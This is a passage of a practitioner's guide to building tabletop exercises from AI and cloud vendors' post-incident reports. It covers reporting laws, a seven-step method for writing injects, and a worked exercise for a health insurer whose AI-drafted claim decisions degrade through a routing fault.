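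Journalism ranges from original reporting to rearranged press material. Hill and Valentino-DeVries went beyond OpenAI's own account of the April update by interviewing its staff, but some of those staff were anonymous, so readers can't judge their motives. BTW Media's *One policy every region* has a useful timeline of the Google outage, but the times come from Google, so the article isn't independent confirmation of them. Newsletters for reliability engineers help readers find material. For example, SRE Weekly's *Issue #481* listed Google's report, Cloudflare's report and Hochstein's commentary together.

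Independent evaluators could in principle fill the hardest gaps, because they can get access to a vendor's internal information without working for the vendor. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved in a security incident. The terms OpenAI announced in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, allow outside assessors to publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

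### What vendors must report, and who sees it

Public bodies assess car safety and investigate serious crashes. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), a collection of availability data, cites two such US agencies and notes that cloud services have no comparable standard evaluation. Newer laws do require some companies to report failures, but mostly to the authorities.

| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | What the public sees |
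|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No duty to publish the reports |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful AI models | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
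| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Major incidents in their IT systems, including those a supplier caused | 4 hours after classing it as major, and 24 hours after noticing it; an update within a further 72 hours; a final report a month after that | Anonymised annual statistics |

Whether Article 73 applies depends on how a customer uses AI. "High-risk" covers listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and pricing life insurance, so the same model can be covered at one company but not at another. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules that the article relies on, to December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company needs to know which date applies to its own system before it can count on receiving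 anything.

Article 55 of the same Act applies more directly to the large AI vendors. Since August 2025, it has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, but it doesn't require anyone to publish those reports either.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but it targets catastrophes, and none of the five failures in this comparison would fall under it. It covers loss of control, tampering with or theft of a model that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Developers report these incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and outsiders can't get the reports through California's public records law. The office's first summary isn't due until 2027, so exercise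 designers have no SB 53 reports or summaries to work from as of December 2026.

DORA covers the widest range of ordinary outages. It has applied since January 2025, so it was in force for Google's outage but not for CrowdStrike's. The duty to report falls on the financial firm, even when the fault is in a vendor's system. Regulators weigh the number of clients affected, the length of the disruption, the cost and any damage to data, including loss of accuracy. An incident in which a model wrote wrong amounts into thousands of claims files might therefore qualify, although the firm would have to notice the errors first. If an incident affects clients' financial interests, the firm must also tell those clients.

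Annual statistics can help a designer choose a realistic scale for an exercise, though they don't identify the vendor or describe the confusion of the first hour. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, already offers a public tool for incidents reported under other European rules. It breaks them down by sector, cause, duration, number of users and "user hours". An outage that stops 2,000 people from working for three hours counts as 6,000 user hours. A designer can compare an invented outage with real ones in the same sector.

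The full reports under DORA are confidential, but every financial firm has copies of its own reports. They cover the firm's actual losses and when its staff noticed the incident, made decisions and recovered, so the compliance department is the best first place for a designer at a bank or an insurer to look.

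## How to turn a report into injects

Post-incident reports tend to explain the cause early, but players should start with something odd in their own work and learn the cause late, if at all. The seven steps below turn a report into injects that follow this order.

Before starting, the designer should choose the decision that the exercise will test. One of the 15 studies reviewed in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) drew on 31 tabletops and recommended building exercises around known problems, such as unclear roles, rather than around scenarios. Choosing the decision first also saves work, because the designer can leave out facts that don't affect it.

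Most of the examples use the clinic company, which now has an AI assistant that reads incoming letters and sorts them into urgent and routine trays. The exercise tests the decision about who may switch off the assistant, and on what evidence.

### Step 1: List every dated fact

For each fact, the designer records where the date comes from, who knew the fact at the time and when it became public. A list for Anthropic's 2025 faults might begin like this (the last column belongs to step 2):

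| Fact | Source | Who knew then | Public from | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August: some requests start going to the wrong servers | Postmortem | Nobody | 17 September | Ground truth |
| 25 August: stray Thai or Chinese characters start to appear in some answers | Postmortem | Users who saw them | 25 August, to those users | Visible |
| 29 August: a load-balancing change sends more requests to the wrong servers | Postmortem | Anthropic knew of the change but not its effect | 17 September | Ground truth |
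| 29 August: complaints jump | Postmortem | Anthropic and the users | 29 August | Visible |
| 9 September: Anthropic announces that a bug affected "a small percentage" of requests | Status notice | Anyone who read the notice | 9 September | Visible |
| Three separate faults caused the complaints | Postmortem | Nobody in August | 17 September | Hindsight |

The "who knew then" column takes the most work because vendors seldom say this directly, though stray remarks can help. In its notice of 9 September, for example, Anthropic mentioned that it had opened an incident "last week", so somebody there was looking into a problem by 7 September at the latest.

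Time zones need care too. Anthropic posted that notice at 00:15 UTC, when it was still the evening of 8 September in New York. A designer who mixes up the zones can have customers reacting to an announcement before the vendor makes it. Where two sources give different times, it is best to list both, choose one later and note the choice.

### Step 2: Take out the hindsight

Each fact then goes into one of three groups. Ground truth is what was happening inside the systems at the time. Visible facts are those a customer could have seen then, in its own work or in public. Hindsight is what people could conclude only by looking back, such as how many faults there were or which clue the engineers had missed. Early in the exercise, players receive only visible facts. The exercise staff hold the ground truth and save the hindsight for the discussion afterwards.

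One sentence of a report can mix these groups. Anthropic gives a figure of 16% for the worst hour of misrouting. The 16% is ground truth, but calling that hour the worst is hindsight, since nobody could have known on 31 August that the next day would be no worse.

Press summaries also mix them. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* lists the three faults together, but a customer could have recognised only the one that left odd characters and broken code. The effects of the other two would have looked like ordinary bad answers.

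The wording of an inject can also include facts known only in hindsight. "A routing fault has affected some users since 5 August" contains four things no customer knew in August: that there was a fault, where it was, that it didn't affect everyone, and when it began. A better inject for the clinics would be a receptionist saying, "I've just found an urgent letter in the routine tray."

Even the choice of events can give away the cause. If every message in the first hour concerns the AI assistant, players will know where to look. Adding two or three harmless events, such as a new scanner in the post room, makes them less sure. The designer can then show the first few injects to a colleague who hasn't read the report. If the colleague names the cause straight away, the injects still contain too much hindsight.

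### Step 3: Shorten the time but keep the lags

Few organisations can run an exercise for as long as the real failure lasted, so the designer has to shorten the timeline without changing the order of events or making a long delay look short.

The last product to recover from Google's outage of June 2025 took about seven and a half hours. To fit this into a three-hour exercise, the designer can divide every interval by 2.5. The repair is then in place after 16 minutes instead of 40, the first notice arrives after 24 instead of 61, and the vendor says it has found the cause after 46 instead of 116. Players still spend the last third of their wait for the first notice worrying about a fault the vendor has already repaired.

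Players still work at normal speed when the scenario clock runs faster, however. If it takes 20 minutes to telephone all twelve clinics, the task uses up 50 minutes of scenario time. Any deadline in an objective therefore has to be labelled as real time or scenario time. It is often better to run the clock at normal speed while players work on a decision and shorten only the waits.

Simple division fails for a quiet degradation that lasts for weeks. Thirty-five days passed between the start of Anthropic's routing fault and the notice of 9 September. In an exercise of three and a half hours, each of those days would last six minutes, and the telephone round would take more than three simulated days. A designer can instead play a few periods in real time and jump between them, for instance from 5 August to 29 August and then to 9 September. The facilitator announces the new date at each jump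 but shouldn't add that the answers have got worse. Players can read the letters from the skipped days and find that out themselves.

Shortening the incident's timeline makes the exercise less realistic. Chambers and colleagues list a realistic time frame among the features that make players think and feel as they would in a real event. HSEEP puts "assumptions and artificialities" on the agenda of the first planning meeting, and a shortened timeline belongs among them.

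The script also needs two times for every fact the vendor learns, one for when the vendor finds out and one for when it tells customers. In the clinic exercise, the vendor finds the fault at 10:20 and posts its first notice at 11:05. Until then, its support desk replies, "We have no open incidents." Whoever plays the vendor needs both times, or they may try to be helpful and reveal what they know too early. State of Oregon's *Appendix E*, a template for the ground truth, has a list of major events that includes scenario events and important expected player actions. A designer can add the vendor's two times to that list.

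### Step 4: Hide the cause and write its symptoms

The cause stays on the ground truth sheet. The designer works out what the faulty system does differently, whose work this changes and who would notice it first. For the clinics, an update might make the assistant read only the first page of each letter. Hospitals often put the request for urgent action on the second page, so on Wednesday a receptionist finds a letter that has spent two days in the wrong tray. The assistant still sorts one-page letters correctly, so players can discover the pattern by comparing the misplaced letters, even though they will never see the vendor's code.

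They also need a wrong explanation that was reasonable at the time. In 2025, for example, some people suspected that Anthropic was serving a worse model to save money. Anthropic denied this in the notice of 9 September, and Willison (2025) drew attention to the denial the same day. At the clinics, a temporary worker started in the post room on the morning of the update, and the staff blame that worker for the misplaced letters.

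A wrong explanation is useful only if it would lead players to act differently than they would if they knew the real cause. A manager who blames the temp, for example, will retrain the temp and leave the assistant running. Players must also be able to find evidence against the explanation, such as a rota showing that the temp was off on Tuesday, when three more letters went astray. If nobody has asked for the rota after 20 minutes, a controller can have someone mention it.

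This step guards against a common weakness in scenarios. Zimmerman, Sestokas and Bongiorno, who write about training for emergency managers, observe that scenario writers usually build their objectives around tasks with an established procedure. Real incidents demand decisions while the situation is still ambiguous. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) summarises Svante Edzén's related argument from 2014 that players should reduce a messy problem to a manageable one during the exercise, rather than have the designer do it for them while planning. A designer who works from a post-incident report is especially likely to simplify the problem in advance, because the vendor's engineers have already made sense of the incident.

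### Step 5: Read each promised fix as a missing control

A vendor that promises staged rollouts after an outage probably released the faulty change all at once. Each promise suggests a control that was missing or too weak, though a promise of "more testing" doesn't mean there was none. The designer can use the promise as a repair that comes late or only partly works, as a question for players to ask the vendor, and as a check on whether their own organisation has the same gap.

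| Promised fix | As a late or partial repair | As a question to the vendor | As a check on the players' organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release of content (CrowdStrike) | The corrected file goes to a fifth of customers first, and the clinics aren't among them | "Can we choose to receive updates later than other customers?" | Does the IT team update all 140 computers at once? |
| Status systems that work when the cloud is down (Google) | The status page comes back 20 minutes after the repair | "What does your status page run on?" | Is the vendor's telephone number stored on the vendor's own cloud? |
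| Quality tests on live systems (Anthropic) | The vendor declares the fault fixed but has tested only one of its models | "What do you test every day, and what has it caught?" | Does anyone read a sample of the assistant's work when nobody is complaining? |

The checks in the last column are often the most valuable, because the players' organisation can act on them the same week. The questions are also worth sending to the real vendor after the exercise. *The ENISA Cybersecurity Exercise Methodology* (ENISA, 2026) warns that testing without key vendors gives "false confidence" and advises planners to map critical dependencies beforehand. When the simulation cell plays the vendor, its replies should be as vague as the vendor's real notices were, or players will rehearse with a much more helpful vendor than the one they have.

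The promised fixes also strengthen the objection that exercises rehearse the last failure. It has less force if the exercise tests a decision, because managers will still have to decide when to stop trusting a system, whatever breaks next. The designer can also vary the scenario, changing one factor at a time:

| Factor | Original exercise | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The vendor updates the assistant | A clinic employee edits the assistant's instructions |
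| Scale | Letters go astray at two clinics | Letters go astray at all twelve |
| Visibility | The assistant puts letters in the wrong tray | The assistant leaves letters unsorted |
| Timing | Monday, 09:30 | Friday, 16:30 |

Changing one factor at a time makes the results easier to interpret. If a team copes well on Monday and badly on Friday afternoon, Friday staffing is a likely reason. If the Friday version also had letters going astray at ten more clinics, nobody could tell which change caused the trouble. Even with a single change, the comparison is rough because players will have learned from the original exercise. A different team can play the variation, but differences between the teams could also affect the results.

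Changing one factor at a time also misses cases in which two changes together do far more harm than either does alone. With four factors of two values each, it covers only five of the 16 combinations, including the original. But a company that runs two exercises a year would need eight years to cover all 16.

### Step 6: Fill the gaps with ranges

When a fact is missing from every source, the designer makes an assumption and labels it as one. The designer then tests whether the right decision is the same at both ends of the assumed range.

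Suppose the clinics receive 40 urgent letters a day, and their continuity plan allows one of them to be misplaced. The assistant becomes unacceptable when it misplaces more than 2.5% of them. No vendor has published a rate for a fault like this one, so the designer has to invent one.

If the range is 5 to 20%, two to eight urgent letters go astray each day. The clinics should stop relying on the assistant at either end of that range, so the simulation cell can pick any value in it.

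If the range is 1 to 20%, the right decision depends on the actual rate. At 1% the clinics lose two urgent letters a week, which the plan allows, and they could reasonably leave the assistant on. If the simulation cell happened to pick 1%, the expected response in the events list would be wrong, and an evaluator would mark down a manager who had judged the evidence well. The designer can either narrow the range to one side of 2.5%, or keep the wide range, write an expected response for each side, and make sure that players can find out which side they are on. A search through one day's trays would probably be enough. If the assistant misplaced 20% of urgent letters, the chance that all 40 of that day's would be in the right tray is 0.8⁴⁰, or about one in 7,500.

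Assumptions that affect the same decision are worth testing together, first all at the mild end and then all at the severe end. For example, an error rate that is tolerable on a normal day may not be if the number of letters has doubled.

The label should give the reason the figure is invented and the source of the range, for example: "Assumption: 5 to 20% of urgent letters misplaced. The vendor published no rate; range agreed with the post room supervisor." A later designer can replace the range if a court case or a second report reveals the real figure.

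### Step 7: Write the injects

The designer now has a hidden timeline and a set of visible facts and symptoms. Each fact or symptom that reaches the players becomes an inject, with an objective, a recipient, a channel and an expected response. In one inject from the clinic exercise, a receptionist telephones the duty manager at 09:40 about a misplaced urgent letter. The manager is expected to have every clinic search its routine tray by 10:10. The objective is to find all misplaced urgent letters within 30 minutes of the first report.

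*Steps in writing an effective Master Scenario Events List* (Renger, Wakelee and colleagues, 2009) covers the essential elements of an events list and recommends steps for writing one, with an example from an operational exercise. Renger and colleagues wrote it because they had found surprisingly little guidance on the subject, even in HSEEP. They describe the list as the blueprint of an operational exercise, with messages meant to test the objectives and keep play going.

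Any line of a draft that neither tests an objective nor prompts an action should come out, even if it is an interesting fact from the post-incident report. The exact wording of the vendor's apology, for example, would probably do neither. A harmless event from step 2 can stay if the objective includes working out which events matter.

ENISA adds a level of organisation that helps in longer exercises. A scenario consists of events, which are broad themes that run for hours. Each event contains incidents with a start and an end, and each incident contains injects. For the clinics, the event is the assistant's decline, one incident is the misplaced letters at the north clinic, and the receptionist's call is an inject. ENISA also advises planners to include what they will measure in the expected response. "Searches the trays" would become "has all twelve clinics search their trays by 10:10",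 so the evaluator knows what to time.

The same guide warns that sending too many injects too quickly can paralyse the players. Vykopal and colleagues, by contrast, describe tabletops as deliberately overwhelming, to simulate the stress of an emergency. Planners can find a middle course by roughly estimating each player's workload. If a manager receives four injects in an hour and each needs 20 minutes of work, the manager has 80 minutes of work to do in 60. That may be intentional if the objective is to see what the manager puts off. Otherwise, one of the injects should be given to another player or cut.

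Sources also differ on how to frame decisions. Chambers and colleagues found support for specific questions with a time limit, such as whether schools should close at this point. ENISA advises against decisions that are obvious or binary and have no real consequences. A yes-or-no question is consistent with both if each answer has real consequences. An example is "Do we switch the assistant off?", where switching it off means that six receptionists spend the afternoon sorting letters, and leaving it on means that a patient may wait two days for a scan.

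Software can take over some of the clerical work. *Model-Based Authoring of SOC Simulation Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes a system built for training staff in security operations centres. A program reads a single scenario file and produces the timeline, the learners' tasks and the assessment data, while a language model writes selected passages of text. Using a single file guards against the common error of moving an event by half an hour and forgetting to update the evaluator's sheet. A designer with a spreadsheet can get much of the same benefit by keeping all event times in one column and having the other sheets refer to it.

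An earlier system came closer to converting reports automatically. Vykopal and colleagues describe a 2023 tool that identifies attackers, incidents and victims in a collection of public articles about cyber incidents. The designer enters a keyword or a sector, and the tool draws up a graph of an incident, adds detail from existing catalogues of cyber threats, and turns the result into text with GPT-2, an early language model. Today's models would write much better text, but the tool's categories don't include who knew what and when, so somebody would still have to do steps 1 and 2.

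### Replaying outages at Google

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running and take turns being on call for alarms, have for years replayed old incidents in a game called "Wheel of Misfortune". Google's *Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* explains the rules. A game master prepares a scenario, picks one engineer as the main person on call and another as backup, and announces an alarm. The engineers describe what they would check or do, and the game master tells them what they would see, such as the graphs on their screens. If they ask another team for help, the game master plays that team. The round lasts 30 to 60 minutes, and the rest of the group watches.

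If the players are stuck on a false lead, the game master can also redirect them, add a message from another team or ask an urgent question, such as how to stop the company losing money. Some teams play every week. Google Cloud published the story of an engineer who had attended weekly sessions before handling their first real incident. O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)* recommends re-creating real incidents from the team's past.

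Google's engineers try to find the cause and repair it, and the game master can answer almost any question about the system. The clinic's duty manager can't repair the vendor's model, so in a customer's version the game master should answer only with what a customer could find out at that moment. Those answers come from the list in step 1.

A British government team that ran a hosting platform for other public services adapted the game in a way that suits customers. *Wheel of Misfortune incident rehearsal for GOV.UK PaaS* (2021) describes how the technical lead thought through what could go wrong with the platform, how to fix each failure, and how it would affect the public and the teams whose services ran on it. Knowing the effects helped the team decide which scenarios to practise first. A clinic or an insurer could likewise rank vendor failures by their effect on patients or policyholders.

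A designer can also use a short game to test a scenario before the full exercise. If two people who won't take part in the exercise play the game over lunch, the designer will learn whether the clues are too obvious or the wrong explanation is unconvincing.

Players may recognise a real case when it is replayed. Google's game masters avoid this by choosing an outage from before the newer staff joined, or one that the older staff have forgotten. They may also invent a failure in a new feature, so that everyone is equally unprepared. These methods work less well with a famous public failure such as CrowdStrike's.

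The designer can deal with this by changing the details a player might remember or look up while keeping the structure of the case. The details to change are the vendor's name, the type of product, the date, any distinctive number such as 78 minutes, and the most famous symptom. The structure is the order of events, the length of the delays, who can see what, and the explanation that turned out to be wrong. The inject based on CrowdStrike replaced the security product with backup software but kept the computers down after the vendor withdrew the file.

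Chambers and colleagues report that real names and details from real events make a scenario more convincing. Inventing the vendor conflicts little with this finding if the players' own workplace is portrayed realistically, and the clinics, rota, forms and names of colleagues can all be real. Chambers and colleagues also note that fictitious places make an exercise easier to reuse with other groups, though somewhat less realistic.

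Some players will recognise the case anyway and may guess the cause early, but they still have to find the misplaced letters and decide what to do with the assistant. Evaluators should ask afterwards who recognised the case, because a quick diagnosis by someone who had read the report shows little about how the team would handle an unfamiliar failure.

### What research shows about learning and realism

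The evidence that exercises work is thin, and most of it comes from medicine and emergency services. Researchers often sort it with the Kirkpatrick model, which has four levels: whether participants liked the training (reaction), whether they learned something (learning), whether they behave differently at work (behaviour) and whether their organisation does better (results).

Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026), in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, found 13 studies of tabletop exercises about disasters with many casualties. Ten measured reaction and ten measured learning. Eight measured performance during the exercise, which the reviewers treat as an extra level between learning and behaviour. Only two measured behaviour at work, and three measured results for the organisation. The only randomised trial, with 83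 paramedic students in Thailand, was also the only study to retest knowledge after a delay, which was one week. The reviewers also summarise two earlier reviews. One covered 70 studies and also found mostly evidence on reaction and learning. The other covered 12 and concluded that tabletops improve knowledge, confidence and performance.

The best evidence from a real emergency comes from the Manchester Arena bombing. Skryabina and colleagues, in a 2020 study that Prashanth and colleagues include, examined an exercise about a suicide bombing and a gun attack. They found that participants used what they had practised when they responded to the Manchester bombing, and that the exercise had helped the system distribute casualties among hospitals. This evidence is encouraging and unusually direct, but it covers only one event, in which the real attack closely resembled the rehearsed one, and nobody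 can know how the same staff would have done without the exercise. It does little to answer the objection that exercises rehearse the last failure.

The research on IT exercises is weaker still. Vykopal and colleagues screened 140 papers and found 14 that met their criteria. Three addressed how to assess participants. Six evaluated the exercise itself, but none of those six reported using a specific research method. The reviewers blame the work of preparing exercises by hand, which leaves organisers little time to assess participants.

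The case for realism rests mostly on professional opinion. Several of the studies that Chambers and colleagues reviewed recommend detailed, plausible scenarios with some ambiguity at the start. But ten of the 15 studies describe a single exercise, often with the organisers' own reflections as the evidence, and only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria. The reviewers used only qualitative findings, so they can't estimate how much a realistic scenario adds to learning. The advice is sensible and easy to follow, but there is no good study to help a designer choose between a perfect replica of a status page and a second evaluator.

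None of these reviews focuses on failures at a technology vendor. Google has an interest in promoting its own game, but it concedes that hypothetical exercises never fully prepare an engineer for being on call. An organisation shouldn't claim that an exercise has made it resilient, but it can treat the specific faults the exercise exposes as real. For example, if the duty manager couldn't find the vendor's telephone number, the organisation doesn't need a trial to establish that the number was hard to find.

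The discussion after the exercise deserves as much planning as the injects, since Vykopal and colleagues found that explicit learning usually happens then, when players reflect on their decisions or discover the hidden parts of the scenario. Chambers and colleagues describe a "hot" debrief straight after the exercise and a "cold" one a few weeks later. At the hot debrief, the players write down what they think went wrong and which decisions they would defend. At the cold debrief, they read the invented vendor's full report, including the hindsight from step 2, as real customers would by then. They mark each decision the new information would have changed. For each marked decision, the group asks whether anyone in the company could have obtained the information on the day.

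## A worked exercise: an insurer whose AI model quietly gets worse

In the three-hour tabletop exercise below, a fictional American health insurer uses an AI model to draft its claim decisions. Over 44 days the drafts get worse, recover and get worse again. The exercise is new to this reference and applies the seven steps above to Anthropic's reports of 2025 and 2026. Nobody has played it yet, so its timings are estimates.

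### The insurer, the players and the two decisions

Each draft proposes to pay or refuse a claim and gives a reason. An examiner then approves it, usually in under a minute. The main claims department has 114 examiners on duty every day of the week, each handling about 44 claims, so it sends about 5,000 requests a day through the vendor's own drafting tool (the direct route). A smaller hospital claims team sends another 500 through a cloud company that sells the same model (the cloud route).

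Such an insurer is plausible. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) summarises a survey in which 16 US states questioned 93 health insurers. Of the AI models for claims adjudication (deciding claims), 62% were in production. Sixty-three insurers said they tested for model drift, a gradual change in how a model performs, and 25 said they didn't. The survey counted some fairly simple statistical models as AI, though, so it doesn't show how many insurers use a language model.

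The exercise has two objectives:

- By the end of each round, the head of claims decides whether examiners may keep relying on the direct route's drafts, with what checks, and what evidence would change that decision.
- By the end of round 3, the compliance officer decides which past claims to reopen and from what date. The officer revises the decision in round 4.

For the first decision, the insurer's continuity plan sets a limit of ten wrong refusals a day caused by the model. This figure is labelled as an assumption, and a real insurer would substitute its own. For the second decision, the evaluator can use *Regulatory Guide 277* (2022) as a good standard to mark against. ASIC, the Australian financial regulator, wrote it for firms that have to put right a failure that cost consumers money. The guide doesn't bind an American insurer, whose compliance department should check it against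 state law before the exercise.

Five people play: the head of claims, the IT manager, the head of complaints, the compliance officer and the medical director. A facilitator runs the session, an evaluator takes notes, and a third member of staff plays everyone else.

### One fault that explains everything

The exercise includes only one defect, in a program that sorts requests by length. Copying all six of Anthropic's faults and harmful changes from 2025 and 2026 would leave the players no time to make decisions.

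On 5 August the vendor opens a group of servers for very long hospital files. These servers condense each file before the model reads it, which can drop an attachment from an ordinary claim. The model then recommends refusing the claim because a referral or an invoice is missing, even though the document is in the original file. The sorting program is supposed to keep ordinary claims away from these servers, but it sends some there that are close to the length limit.

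| From | What changes | Misrouted, direct route | Misrouted, cloud route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August | The long-file servers open | 0.8% | None |
| 12 August | The cloud company starts using the sorting program | 0.8% | Up to 0.18% |
| 29 August | A routine change gives the long-file servers a larger share of the work | 0.8 to 16% | Up to 0.18% |
| 4 September | The vendor repairs the program on the direct route by enforcing a strict length limit | None | Up to 0.18% |
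| 10 September | The vendor adds a long standing instruction to its drafting tool, which pushes many ordinary claims over the new limit | 4 to 16% | Up to 0.18% |
| 14 September | The vendor withdraws the instruction | None | Up to 0.18% |
| 18 September | The repair reaches the cloud company | None | None |

Every later event affects the same program. The routine change of 29 August makes an existing mistake more frequent. The repair reaches the cloud route two weeks late because the cloud company installs the vendor's releases on its own timetable. The repair then leads to the relapse, because its strict limit causes trouble as soon as something makes every request longer. The relapse affects only the direct route, because requests on the cloud route don't pass through the drafting tool.

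The conflicting complaints have the same cause. An examiner's session stays on the server where it starts, so one examiner may get bad drafts all day while the examiner at the next desk gets none, and the hospital claims team sees almost nothing wrong.

The rates up to 4 September and all the cloud route's rates come from Anthropic's 2025 postmortem. The timing of the relapse (six good days, then four bad ones) follows Anthropic's April 2026 report. The relapse rate of 4 to 16% and the direct route's full recovery on 4 September are labelled assumptions; the real rollout took until 16 September.

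This story is simpler than the real 2025 incident, in which the complaints had three causes. Players who assume a single cause here will be right partly by luck, and the facilitator should tell them so afterwards.

### How many drafts go wrong, and how many to check

Of the 5,000 daily requests on the direct route, 40 go to the wrong servers at a 0.8% misrouting rate and 800 at 16%. The 800 is an upper bound because the 16% rate was the peak for a single hour.

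Anthropic also didn't publish what share of misrouted answers was visibly wrong. The exercise depends heavily on that share, so the designer should prepare two versions. In the obvious version, every misrouted draft wrongly refuses a claim. In the subtle version, one in ten does and the rest are fine.

If a share *p* of drafts is bad, the chance that *n* randomly chosen drafts are all good is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one bad draft, the players need to check enough drafts to bring this down to 5%, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

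| | 0.8% misrouted | 16% misrouted |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted drafts a day | 40 | 800 |
| Obvious version: wrong refusals a day | 40 | 800 |
| Obvious version: drafts to check | 373 | 18 |
| Subtle version: wrong refusals a day | 4 | 80 |
| Subtle version: drafts to check | About 3,740 | 186 |

The formula is for a very large pool of drafts. If the players sample from a single day's 5,000 drafts and exactly four are bad, checking about 2,640 is enough, but that is still more than half.

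The exercise also assumes that only the long-file servers lose attachments, so properly routed drafts never contain this error. If 1% of them did, one bad draft would prove nothing, and the players would have to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of about 1.8%. They would need roughly 2,300 drafts, even in the obvious version, to have a 95% chance of noticing the difference with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

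Sticky routing causes more trouble. If the vendor routed each request independently, an examiner who made 44 requests in a day would have a 1 − 0.992⁴⁴, or about 30%, chance of getting at least one misrouted draft. About 34 of the 114 examiners would get one each day. This happens to match the 30% or so of Claude Code users whom Anthropic counted as affected, but it doesn't mean those users typically made 44 requests, because the misrouting rate changed during the month and their requests weren't independent.

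In the exercise, each examiner keeps one session open all day. The chance of a bad session is then 0.8% rather than 30%, but an examiner who gets one receives 44 misrouted drafts in a row. On an average day, about one of the 114 examiners has a bad session. On 40% of days (0.992¹¹⁴) nobody does, so even a perfect check would find nothing.

This weakens the sample of 373. If the players draw it from one day's work, the chance of catching a bad draft is about 59% instead of 95%. Checking 75 drafts a day for five days raises the chance to about 89%. The players should also draw from as many examiners as they can, because 44 drafts from one desk reveal little about the other 113. Stickiness helps once they have found a bad draft, because the rest of that session is probably bad too.

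Counting refusals takes less work than reading drafts. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), from the US health policy organisation KFF, found that insurers on the federal marketplace refused 19% of claims from providers in their networks. Administrative reasons, such as missing information, made up 25% of the reasons they gave. For this insurer, those figures suggest about 950 refusals a day, of which some 240 are administrative. The estimate is rough because one claim can have several reasons. The early fault raises the 240 to about 280 in the obvious version, which a weekly chart would show, but adds only four in the subtle version, which nobody would notice.

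### Forty-four days in four rounds

The story runs from the first misrouted request on 5 August to the last repair on 18 September. A 15-minute briefing and a 25-minute debrief leave 140 minutes for play. Dividing this time equally among the days would give 76 minutes to the first 24 days, when little seems to happen, and only 19 to the six days with the hardest decision. The exercise therefore covers one or two mornings from each period, played at normal speed.

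| Round | Days covered | Mornings played | Exercise time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24, from 5 August | Thursday 28 August | 0:15 to 0:50 |
| 2 | 6, from 29 August | Tuesday 2 September | 0:50 to 1:30 |
| 3 | 6, from 4 September | Tuesday 9 September | 1:30 to 2:00 |
| 4 | 8, from 10 September | Friday 12 and Thursday 18 September | 2:00 to 2:35 |

At the start of each round, the players receive a folder of 40 randomly chosen drafts from the direct route, with the claim files but no comment. The round 1 folder contains no errors, which is realistic because even in the obvious version, at an error rate of 0.8%, a random sample of 40 would have none nearly three times out of four. The round 2 folder has six wrong refusals in the obvious version and one in the subtle version. The round 3 folder again has no errors. For round 4, the staff choose a relapse rate from the range before play and prepare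 the folder to match.

The wrong explanation in this exercise is a new claim form, which the insurer introduced on 4 August. Many people believe that customers are attaching papers in the wrong place. A manager who accepts this will rewrite the form and leave the model alone. The hospital claims team uses the same form without trouble, which is evidence against this explanation.

### The events list

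The table uses the dates from the source reports so that a designer can trace each event. Before the exercise, the designer should shift every date by the same number of whole weeks to preserve the weekdays, and check whether any new date is a public holiday. Every message begins with "EXERCISE ONLY", which the table omits.

| No. | Exercise time | Date | Channel | To | Text | Source fact or labelled assumption | Expected response |
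|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:15 | 28 August | Email from a team leader | Head of claims | "Nearly all of Dana's drafts since yesterday morning say papers are missing, and the papers are there. Everyone else says theirs are fine. I blame the new form." | Anthropic: follow-up requests tended to stay on the wrong server. Assumption: one examiner has a bad session | Opens Dana's files; checks other examiners' work for the same error |
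| 2 | 0:22 | 28 August | Email from the hospital claims team | Head of claims | "I hear people are grumbling about the AI. We've had no trouble all month. Same model, same form." | Anthropic: misrouting on one cloud route peaked at 0.18% | Asks how each team connects to the model; doubts the explanation about the form |
| 3 | 0:30 | 28 August | Call from a hospital's billing office | Head of complaints | "You refused four of our claims this month for a missing referral. All four had one. We've sent them in again, but I thought you'd want to know." | KFF: claims that insurers pay after resubmission drop out of the refusal figures. Assumption: four claims | Traces the four drafts to a route and a session; asks for a weekly count of refusals by reason |
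| 4 | 0:50 | 2 September | Chart from the complaints team | All players | "Staff complaints about AI drafts: 3, 4 and 2 in the last three full weeks. Since Friday: 31." | Anthropic: complaints jumped on 29 August. Assumption: the numbers | Reads the folder; decides what examiners may still rely on |
| 5 | 0:58 | 2 September | Email from the vendor's support desk | IT manager | "We have no open incidents. Results can vary with the way you word requests." | Anthropic described the routing fault publicly only on 9 September. Assumption: the reply | Treats the reply as a lack of information; decides without waiting for the vendor |
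| 6 | 1:05 | 2 September | Automatic email | IT manager | "Reminder: the nightly clean-up deletes AI request logs after 30 days. You don't need to do anything." | Assumption: the 30 days. ASIC advises firms to secure records early, before automatic erasure | Stops the deletion today |
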